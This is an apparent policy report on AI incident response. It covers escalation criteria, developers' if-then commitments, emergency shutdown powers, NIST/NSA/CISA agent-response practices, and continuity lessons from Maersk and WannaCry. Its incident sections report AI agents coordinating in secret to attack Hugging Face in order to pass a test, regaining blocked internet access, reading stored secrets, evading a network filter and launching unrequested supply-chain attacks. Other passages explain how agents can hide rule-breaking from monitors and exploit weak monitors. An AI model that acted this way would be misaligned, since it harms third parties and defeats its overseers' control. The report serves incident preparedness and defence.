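These scales grade cyber incidents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| AI's role | Did an AI system help cause the incident? |
| Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example as a military matter? |
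| Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did somebody steal a model's parameters, or did the developer lose control? |
| Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together |
| Harm | Has a recognised kind of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? |
| Spread | Does containment require several countries to work together? |
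| Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere? |

The answers lead to one of three outcomes: escalate (countries need to coordinate), alert (they should share information or offer support) or discard.

Institutions can escalate a warning immediately even if nobody has been hurt. A developer may see its model giving advice on a weapon and never learn whether somebody built one, so a rule that requires confirmed harm could delay action until it is too late. Gomez and colleagues leave out the attacker's intent because responders rarely know it at the start. This is a reason to leave the cause out of a first report, even though the US definition of a control incident depends on the cause.

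The team tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, including the spying campaign that used Claude, two led to an alert, and three were discarded. One of the discarded cases was a school shooting. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's violent conversations beforehand, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The case failed the first criterion because AI had not caused the attack, yet the conversations would have been an urgent warning for the local police. Developers therefore need a separate rule for dangers they learn about through their products.

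Harms that build up from many small events are harder to grade. At the peak of one episode, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people an hour. A single image might rate a 2 or 3 for severity, so the criteria group such images together. The paper reports that grouping led to escalation, although the episode did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm on the written scale. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement, and another team might have decided differently.

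Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. An alarm that was always on would be useless, so Gomez and colleagues propose setting a tolerated level, as banks do for fraud losses, and escalating when the rate rises abnormally. For example, a regulator might require a report if the share stayed above 0.08% for four weeks. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, and someone would have to decide whether to accept 500,000 people as the baseline.

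### Graded emergencies in China

China has added AI to the emergency system it already uses for floods and epidemics. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for signs of them, responding, and rebuilding. In September 2025, a national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI, with ten types of incident and four levels of severity. In the wider emergency system, the severity level also helps determine who is in charge. A county normally handles an ordinary incident, while a province takes charge of incidents at the two most serious levels.

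China's AI rules mostly address harmful content and security faults. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under it, a model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protection and oversight before work continues, and one that crosses a "red line" may face limits on its development or release. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make such thresholds compulsory. Developers of many public AI services must already register their models and pass a security assessment, so officials could refuse to register a model whose developer had set no thresholds.

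In early 2026, an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned firms and government agencies, and the national cyber emergency team warned that it might misread an instruction and delete emails or production data. The case shows that China can act quickly where the state already controls the users. It is weaker evidence about how regulators would handle a private developer whose most valuable model had crossed a red line.

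### Promises made in advance

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), by Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, describes a commitment that a developer could make. If a model has a specified capability, the developer will delay its release or further development until specified protections are in place.

His main example is a model that can guide a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education but no relevant expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. The commitment applies if the model gives that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably prevent such help, and must store its parameters where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should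 not release the model or even keep it.

Nobody can directly test whether an AI model could replace an expert in dangerous biological work, so testers use substitutes, such as laboratory work with a harmless microbe or questions about biology. A model that does badly on easy questions is unlikely to replace an expert, but a good score does not prove that it could. Developers can therefore act when tests suggest that the capability is close, much as flood planners set a trigger for action well before the tipping point.

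The approach appeals to people who disagree about timing because it requires protection only once models become dangerous, and little more than testing until then. The Carnegie Endowment paper concedes that such promises suit sudden, preventable disasters better than harms that accumulate. It also doubts that voluntary promises will keep companies from racing towards large profits. It suggests an escape clause that releases a developer if a rival without similar commitments is close to building a more capable model. The clause makes developers more willing to promise, but the promise may lapse when competition is most intense.

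*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers what people might have promised in 2020. One plausible condition for a pause was an AI that looked deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have now done this, or come close, and that companies should pause. This is a fair warning that people get used to what once alarmed them. But a condition as loose as "looks deceptive" could also apply to a contrived laboratory test, so a usable commitment has to specify the test, the pass mark and who judges the result.

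### An automatic stop on the stock market

US stock exchanges follow a preset rule for halting trading, so no one has to decide during a crisis. If the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, all exchanges halt share trading for 15 minutes. They halt it for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. The 7% and 13% halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of a normal trading day.

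In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the index fell 7%, the threshold for a trading halt, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The halts gave traders time to check information and find cash but did not prevent further losses. On 16 March, the index closed down 12%, about one percentage point short of the next threshold.

A known threshold may also encourage the rush it is meant to interrupt. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how a circuit breaker can increase volatility and make prices more likely to reach the threshold.

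China's experience fits this account. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closed the market if it fell 7%. On the first day, the market fell 5%, reopened and reached 7% within minutes. The same thing happened three days later, and regulators suspended the rule. Investors had other reasons to sell, so this doesn't prove that the rule caused the rush. In the US, by contrast, an industry working group that reviewed the March 2020 halts concluded that they had worked as intended and calmed the market, though its members included exchanges that operate the rule. The wider gap between the US thresholds may help, because traders who return after the first halt are not already close to the next.

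This rule would be hard to copy for dangerous AI capabilities. Everyone can see a share index at the same moment, but developers run many of the important AI tests themselves and can dispute what a score means. A developer near a threshold that would stop its work also has a reason to release early or test less thoroughly. Automatic stops look more practical inside a training system, where software could, for example, end a run as soon as an agent contacts an address outside an approved list.

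### How developers' commitments fared in 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached one of its danger thresholds. In February 2026, however, it removed its pledge to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic cited collective action problems, meaning that one company gains little safety by stopping while others continue. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR's policy director feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually with no clear point at which to stop.

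Anthropic later stopped some work but did not restore the old pledge. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together, and the company committed to hosting outside evaluators.

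OpenAI also changed its rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, the original framework barred OpenAI from further developing a model that was still rated "critical" after safety measures. The April 2025 version allows development to continue once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the critical level for cyberattack skills. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and from reports by Reuters, Axios, AFP and the Press Trust of India.

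| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was critical, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stronger controls |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra critical |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra, with its full cyber abilities reserved for a small group of testers |
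| 20 September | Stopped a training run after an agent got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot |
| By 25 September | Said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |
| 28 September | Had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to press reports |

The pause on 7 August resembles an if-then commitment with a buffer, because OpenAI acted on a capability it could not yet confirm. But the critical rating did not keep Astra off the market for long. Whether that broke the spirit of the commitment depends on whether the safeguards were adequate, which OpenAI judged for itself. In AISI's simulated tests with Astra's cyber filters switched off, a pre-release version carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. This shows how much depended on the filters and other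 controls, though it does not measure how often the filtered version would carry out such an attack.

Most of the later stops followed incidents, including the Hugging Face attack in July, or bad results in internal tests. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, despite the commercial cost, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is good evidence that a leading company can stop, but weaker evidence that it will do so because of a promise it made years earlier. Unlike a market halt, the September pause had no fixed end. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which only OpenAI could judge.

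California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million. Developers can still revise their frameworks, so the law does more to prevent them from quietly breaking a commitment than from openly withdrawing it.

### Emergency powers

If a company will not stop, a government needs legal authority to make it stop. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but the ordinary procedure may be slow. One reason to agree emergency powers in advance is speed. In the earlier time budget, doing so cut the time needed for the decision from 40 days to five. Lawmakers can also debate the limits of these powers more carefully before a crisis than during one. In March 2020, for example, the UK's Coronavirus Act went from introduction to law in six days.

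Emergency powers can outlast their purpose. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and kept it for almost two years. Police used it to put climate activists under house arrest before a UN conference, and a law of October 2017 made several of the powers permanent. Internet shutdowns are probably the closest precedent for an order to switch off an AI service. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many during protests or conflicts. A government could also misuse an AI shutdown order to silence critics or help a favoured company.

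An expiry date is a weak safeguard if the person who holds the power can renew it alone. US national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents have extended the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. Under the UK's stricter Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Strict safeguards may also lead ministers to use other laws. During the pandemic, they did not use this Act and relied instead on public health law and the new Coronavirus Act, which had a two-year limit and a Commons vote every six months.

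A narrow law could let one named minister suspend a specified AI model for 72 hours on written technical advice. A judge would have to approve any extension, and the legislature would also have to approve any suspension beyond 30 days. The company would have to comply at once but could appeal and claim compensation for an unjustified order. Before signing, the minister would need a list of the hospitals and other essential services that rely on the model. After each suspension, an independent reviewer would publish the reasons for the order and say whether the evidence had justified it.

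## What should happen in the first hours and days of an incident?

When a company finds an intruder in its network, its security team usually disconnects the affected machine, copies the disk as evidence, closes the way in and restores the machine from a clean backup. NIST's guide to cyber incident response, Special Publication 800-61 (2025), explains how to organise this work. The routine works less well when the intruder is an AI agent, and the company may be slow to suspect one of its own agents.

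### Why ordinary cyber response fits AI agents badly

In May 2026, NIST held a workshop with more than 400 people from government, industry and research to find out where the usual procedures fail. According to MeriTalk, NIST concludes in its summary, Internal Report 8621, that procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

Disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent, because the agent can act through several tools and online services, according to ExecutiveGov's account of the workshop. Suppose a travel company's booking agent, which runs on one server but can also use the company's email, a payment service and a cloud account, starts sending customers' details to strangers. If it has used the cloud account to start a second program, that program will keep running after staff unplug the server. Workshop participants therefore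 want responders to restrict what an agent can access as well as isolate the machine it runs on. Staff could revoke the booking agent's access to email, payments and the cloud, together or one at a time, but they can only do this quickly if the company keeps a list of what each agent is allowed to use.

Investigators can often reproduce a failure in ordinary software by giving the program the same input. An AI model may respond differently each time, so records made during the incident may be the only good evidence. Standard security tools record log-ins and network connections but can miss a hidden instruction or a change in an agent's behaviour. Participants want organisations to log the agent's reasoning as well. These logs may contain customers' private information, so a company has to decide in advance what to keep and who may read it.

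Even then, other companies may hold the evidence. The travel company may have bought its agent from a reseller, which runs one company's model on another company's cloud. Each has some of the records, and perhaps only one can fix the fault. Participants recommended contracts that include audit rights and a promise to hand over evidence. That's sensible, although a small customer may struggle to get such terms from a large developer.

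According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to revise its guide, perhaps with one part on cyber incidents involving AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction. NIST has set no deadline.

### The ten practices of October 2026

The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October are mainly for developers, but companies that use powerful agents can follow them too. The summary below draws on accounts by the National Law Review and The Vanguard USA.

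| Phase | Practice | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need, restrict them to approved network addresses, and build ways to stop them quickly |
| | 2. People and procedures | Score severity, run drills and give outsiders a way to report problems; start a run only if senior leaders accept the risk |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Define what each agent may do, then watch the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network |
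| | 4. Checks on the monitors | Test the monitors by attacking them, and keep agents away from monitors and logs |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keep the model's parameters, its computing environment and tamper-resistant logs; check whether similar agents did the same thing |
| | 6. Shutdown | Stop affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, revoke credentials and rebuild compromised systems |
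| Recover | 7. Containment | Rebuild from verified copies and confirm that the controls work before restarting |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Tell the owners of compromised systems, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders |
| | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses |
| | 10. The public | Share details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

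The agencies tell operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the operators' controls, so much of the advice covers what to do after a control fails. For instance, an operator can plant canaries, which are decoys, such as a fake password, that no agent needs for its task. If an agent uses one, the operator knows the agent has gone beyond its permitted area, even if no other monitor detected it.

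Monitors can also fail. Some are AI models that read an agent's output, which may contain something that exploits a weakness in the monitor. When investigators use AI to analyse an incident, the agencies want people to verify the key facts and want any cross-checking models to come from a different family, presumably because related models can share blind spots. The shutdown policy should also apply when a monitor breaks down or an agent tampers with it, so that no run continues unobserved.

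An operator who finished collecting evidence before stopping an agent would give it time to do more harm, even though the numbered steps list evidence before shutdown. To collect evidence without delaying the shutdown, the operator needs logs that are already running when the incident starts and that the agent cannot access. The logs should include actions that the controls blocked, because failed attempts may reveal what the agent was trying to do.

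Recovering from an incident during training is more complicated than in ordinary computing, because a model in training learns from whatever earns a reward. If it earned rewards by getting round a control, it may try again even after the server is rebuilt. If the developer then penalises only the attempts that monitors catch, the model may learn to hide them. The agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect. They also suggest replaying the incident to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it.

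According to a TechRadar opinion piece, the monitoring practice omits the accounts and access tokens that a deployed agent uses to act. The author's company may profit from the extra monitoring, but the objection is a good one because when an agent logs in to another system, that system keeps its own record of what the account did, which the agent usually can't alter.

The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review predicts that they will become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will influence contracts and insurance questionnaires.

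### If the operator cannot stop the agent

Most of these practices depend on the operator still being able to switch off its agents. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) consider worse cases, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic consequences. They found that developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

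Their main recommendations cover three stages:

- **Detection.** Governments and developers should agree on what loss of control means and how to recognise it. Developers and researchers should make their tests more reliable, and governments should improve information sharing, including the tracking of computing resources.
- **Escalation.** Developers should write escalation protocols and rehearse them. Governments should consider compulsory reporting, protect whistleblowers and coordinate with other countries.
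- **Containment.** Developers should prepare measures that are fast and flexible, and support research into better ones. Governments should help to protect model parameters from theft.

A company could act on the escalation advice within weeks, because it mostly involves deciding who does what. Containment is harder. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, and warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. For example, an operator can stop a model on its own computers, but if copies are running on rented servers in five countries, the operator needs help from every provider. This supports the US agencies' advice to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy a model's parameters or run a model unmonitored.

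### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards off. Agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages through a shared internal service, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face while looking for a way to pass the test. The dates come mainly from two OpenAI publications, its technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

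| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a cyber test, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by agents crashes the shared service |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes the service offline, preserves its storage and revokes the agents' credentials |
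| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI system |
| 19 July | OpenAI investigates a further alert and begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
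| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one |

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends. This may be a coincidence, but a company whose senior staff are available only on weekdays would have had nobody to make these decisions.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models. The company was still checking whether the agents had reached any customer data. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face had already begun to contain the damage and reconstruct the attack by the time the two companies' security teams spoke.

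The known scale of the incident grew for weeks. On 28 July, OpenAI said that agents had also used accounts on four other services. Its August report found that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The report did not give the number of agents involved.

An early estimate of an incident's size can be far too low, so responders should not let it limit their search. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously thought one or two agents were responsible, and that OpenAI accepted METR's figure of about 700. That figure came from an independent investigation, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* as a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices.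 According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents had used a message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Disconnecting a single machine would have achieved little, because hundreds of agents in separate environments could continue each other's work. An investigator who reran one agent might also have seen nothing wrong, because some agents read the message board, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part.

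The investigators had better access than METR later got at Anthropic. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise, but they still needed the company's permission to be there. ExecutiveGov reports that a US Senate bill introduced in September would create a five-member federal board, without regulatory powers, to investigate major cyber incidents and emerging risks from AI. Such a board could make investigations less dependent on companies' permission.

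### What would have shortened the delays?

The agencies published their practices three months after the attack, so the advice unsurprisingly fits what went wrong. The case can illustrate the practices, but it doesn't test them independently.

| Delay | Length | Most relevant practice |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting of the message board to the service going offline | About 40 days | 2: severity scores and drills |
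| Alert of 27 June to the service going offline | 8 days | 6: shutdown |
| Start of the attack to the alert of 19 July | 8 days | 3 and 4: monitoring |
| Hugging Face's announcement to OpenAI identifying its agents | 4 days | 2: a way for outsiders to report |
| Identification to telling Hugging Face | Same day | 8: affected parties |
| Identification to the full reports | 37 days | 10: the public |

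The longest delay resulted from poor communication inside OpenAI. One team had seen the message board in late May, and the responders on 27 June recognised it too, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know that it existed or why it mattered. An agreed severity scale could have helped if it had required staff to tell leaders about unauthorised communication between agents. Staff would also have needed practice in recognising such communication, because one agent leaving a note for another may not look like an emergency.

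OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July but resumed testing two days later, and the agents were back on the internet the day after that. Stopping the test eight days earlier, on 27 June, might not have prevented the attack if testing had then resumed in the same way.

More careful recovery therefore had the best chance of preventing the attack, but it might still have failed. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, and the agents found others. Replaying the June incident would have tested only the known routes, so OpenAI would also have needed testers to look for new ones. Rebuilding the service could not change the model, which had been in training while agents were using the first message board. After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the model's parameters and began training its newer models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

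Better monitoring could have raised the alert earlier. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, at least eight days before the alert of 19 July. However, it had already used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors used in its review, so it is less clear how well the June version would have done. The alerts that prompted action came from conventional security monitoring, which supports the view of Somani and colleagues that such tools are essential but may not be enough.

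OpenAI also suffered damage in the four days after Hugging Face's announcement. Agents had been working their way into OpenAI's internal network since 13 July, and on the 19th they gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI's investigation began with its own alert, three days after Hugging Face had announced that an autonomous AI system was responsible for the breach there. OpenAI might have avoided some of this damage if every company running large cyber tests had compared its logs with Hugging Face's evidence on 16 July.

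An office that could ask every developer at once would have been more useful than a hotline at each one, because Hugging Face did not know which developer to call. CAISSI, which already receives voluntary reports from developers, could perhaps do this.

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection and published preliminary findings the next day. Its full account took five more weeks, which seems reasonable because other defenders already had the outline. By contrast, Australia heard about the Medicare access after 84 days.

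### Speed, evidence and needless shutdowns

OpenAI has since changed its rules so that, after the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company has also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

The cost-loss rule shows why such a default makes sense for an internal test. Suppose a pause wastes $50,000 of computing and staff time, while a break-in at another company would cost $10 million. If pausing would prevent the break-in, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above 0.5%, so the developer could accept up to 199 false alarms for every genuine one. If the same model also serves the public, and suspending that service would cost $5 million, the threshold for suspending it is 50%. An alert that justifies pausing the test may therefore be far too weak to justify suspending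 the service.

For some incidents, a response within half an hour is too slow. During the attack, one agent gave another a six-minute deadline. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

A shutdown need not cover everything, whether or not it is automatic. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that the US agencies make pausing similar agents conditional on the severity of the incident. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns in its response guidance that operators who can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend a whole system unnecessarily. Good records make a narrower response possible. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, and its models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. In hindsight, removing those tasks, 22% of the total, could have removed most of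 the motive for the attack while the other tests continued. Responders could hardly have relied on this in the first hour, but it might have helped them decide what to restart.

A hasty shutdown can also destroy evidence, for instance if staff delete the machine an agent was using. It is usually better to cut the agent's network access, revoke its credentials and save a copy of the machine before rebuilding. The saved evidence can prevent a second incident only if someone examines it before the restart. OpenAI preserved the storage of its shared service on 5 July, but testing resumed before the leaders in charge understood what the agents had been doing there.

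Investigators can take several days to trace the cause of an incident in an internal test, where the main harm is delayed research. But suspending a service that people rely on does further harm each day, so responders have to restore the unaffected parts as soon as they can tell from the logs which agents and permissions caused the trouble.

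## How do essential services keep running and recover?

A hospital can manage without its payroll software for a week, but it needs blood-test results within hours. Managers have to set these time limits before an incident, because during one every department will want its own system restored first.

- **Recovery time objective:** how soon after a failure an organisation aims to have a system working again.
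- **Recovery point objective:** how much recent data it is prepared to lose, measured in time. A bank with an objective of one hour must copy its records at least once an hour.
- **Impact tolerance:** the longest or worst disruption to an essential service that its provider has decided to accept.

Recovery objectives apply to systems and data, while an impact tolerance applies to the service people receive, so a bank can meet every objective and still exceed its tolerance. Suppose a bank will accept at most 24 hours without payments. It aims to restore its network in six hours, its log-in system in eight and its payment software in six, and then needs another six to check the records. These steps must happen in sequence, so customers wait 26 hours.

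### What regulators require of banks

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, requires each firm to start by drawing up a short list of its important services. For each service, the firm sets a tolerance for disruption at the point where any more would threaten the firm, insurance policyholders or, for some firms, the UK's financial stability. The tolerance must include a length of time and may include other measures, such as the number of interrupted transactions. The firm's recovery objectives must fall within that tolerance.

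When setting a tolerance, a firm should assume that disruption will happen and ignore its cause and probability. This avoids the arguments over likelihood that complicate national risk assessments. A bank, for example, doesn't need to decide whether an attacker, a faulty update or an AI agent is most likely to stop its payments. Causes do matter in testing, because the firm must stay within its tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational Resilience* (2021) mentions a stricter standard, "extreme" but plausible, for financial market infrastructure such as clearing houses.

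Firms had until 31 March 2025 to meet the requirement. It still applies when they use outside suppliers, so a bank that relies on an AI company for fraud checks has to plan for that company's failure. However, the regulator accepts that rapid technological change may leave a firm unable to stay within a tolerance, since improvements take time. This is realistic, but it makes the rule least strict during rapid change, when AI is most likely to cause trouble.

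Keeping a service running can also do more harm than suspending it. If an AI agent has altered a bank's account records and the bank can't tell which ones, every new payment may spread the error. The regulator therefore doesn't want firms to restore a service too early just to meet a tolerance.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies (EUR-Lex, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*). It has applied since 17 January 2025 (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, 2022). Its final text (Council of the EU, 2022) gives more detail than the British rules on how firms should prepare. All but the smallest firms must keep spare computing capacity and practise switching to it at least once a year. They must restore backups on systems that are physically and logically separate from the ones that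 failed, then check that the data are correct. Detailed rules (European Union, 2024) require continuity plans to specify a recovery time objective and a recovery point objective for critical functions.

DORA also required European regulators to write testing rules that account for a supplier's insolvency and political risks in its home country. Both could matter to a European bank that rents its AI models from an American company.

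A British firm can choose the cheapest way to protect a service, but supervisors must then judge whether the tolerance it set allows too much disruption. Compliance with DORA's instructions is easier to check, though a firm could follow many of them and still recover too slowly.

### The resilience triangle

A time limit can't compare a short total stoppage with a long partial one. In 2003 the earthquake engineer Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed a measure that can. They plotted the quality of a service, Q, as a percentage of its normal level over time. After a shock the line drops and then climbs back, and the gap between it and 100% forms a rough triangle. The area of the gap is the loss:

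loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt,

added up from the shock to full recovery. Suppose a service falls to 40% and recovers steadily over ten days. The loss is half of 60 × 10, or 300 percentage-point days.

| Preparation | Lowest level | Days to recover | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10 | 300 |
| Faster recovery | 40% | 5 | 150 |
| Fallback, such as a paper system | 70% | 10 | 150 |
| Both | 70% | 5 | 75 |

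In this example, halving the recovery time reduces the loss as much as halving the initial drop. The fallback figure is correct only if the service keeps improving from 70% throughout the ten days. If the paper system holds the service at 70% but adds nothing to what the repaired computers can handle, there is no improvement until day five and the loss is 225. Planners should therefore check whether staff can run the paper system alongside the computers as the computers come back.

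The measure counts every lost percentage point equally. A day with no service and ten days at 90% both lose 100 percentage-point days, but a dialysis clinic could survive ten days at 90% and not a day with no service. An organisation therefore needs an impact tolerance to rule out intolerable stoppages, and can use the measure to compare ways of reducing the remaining disruption.

### Maersk and the copy in Lagos

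On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya reached the Danish shipping company Maersk through accounting software that the company used in Ukraine. A network administrator had logged on to the server running that software the day before. Using the administrator's stolen credentials, the malware infected 55,000 users' computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, according to Computer Weekly. No committee could have acted in that time, so Maersk had to rely almost entirely on recovery.

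Maersk had backups, but NotPetya's makers had designed it to destroy backups connected to the network. Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms* reports that the company thought it had also lost every copy of its Active Directory, the Microsoft system that records who may use which parts of a network. One copy survived in Lagos because a power cut had taken the office offline during the attack. Staff removed the machine and flew it to Copenhagen.

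Maersk then had to restore systems in the right order, because staff couldn't use most applications until the network could recognise them. Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* reports that the company designed a new, more secure version of Windows and fetched the Lagos copy in the first three days, then built 2,000 laptops and rebuilt the Active Directory between the fourth and ninth days. Backups on Linux machines, mainframes and the main storage network still worked because the malware had not infected those systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025).

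Maersk reinstalled software on 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days. Its chairman said staff handled about 80% of the usual volume by hand during that time, SecurityWeek reports. Staff set up WhatsApp groups within minutes to replace the company's own communications, according to Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed*.

If manual work had kept the service at 80% for all ten days, the loss would have been 200 percentage-point days, compared with 1,000 for a complete stop. The true loss was probably higher, since staff can hardly have reached 80% in the first hours. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Adam Banks, who led the technical recovery, thought the Lagos copy had saved up to four weeks. Even if exhausted staff could have kept the service at 80% for four more weeks, the loss would have grown by 560 percentage-point days.

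Reports differ on when Maersk recovered, partly because they refer to different stages of recovery. On 3 July the company announced that it could reopen its key applications. Smith (2017), in *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack*, took this to mean that all its systems were back. The ten-day figure covers the full reinstallation. A recovery time objective has to specify which stage it refers to, because customers may care only about being able to book a container.

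Maersk's *Annual Magazine 2017/18* (2018) put the effect on profitability at $250–300 million, mostly in the third quarter. The company's recovery was impressive, but it depended on a power cut. Andy Powell, who later became its security chief, said that nine days was too long to recover the Active Directory. He also concluded that a company needs offline backups and regular checks that they work.

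### The NHS and WannaCry

Six weeks before NotPetya, the WannaCry ransomware spread through England's National Health Service (NHS). A 2018 review by William Smart, the NHS's chief information officer, found that the attack had disrupted at least 80 of 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. Only 34 had infected computers that locked staff out. The other 46 were disrupted for reasons such as having shut down email or disconnected equipment as a precaution.

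Those precautions may have been sensible, since nobody knew at first how far the malware would spread. But a trust that can disconnect only its whole network loses every service that depends on it. DORA requires financial firms to build networks that they can cut into segments immediately. The same design would let a hospital isolate its offices without losing its scanners.

During the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, NHS hospitals turned to pen and paper and diverted some emergency patients. The UK's National Audit Office estimated that the NHS cancelled more than 19,000 appointments in about a week. It also found that the health department had a response plan but had never tested it with local organisations, so it wasn't immediately clear who should lead. Many local bodies couldn't email national officials and used personal phones and WhatsApp instead. Plans for computer failures need to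 include a printed contact list.

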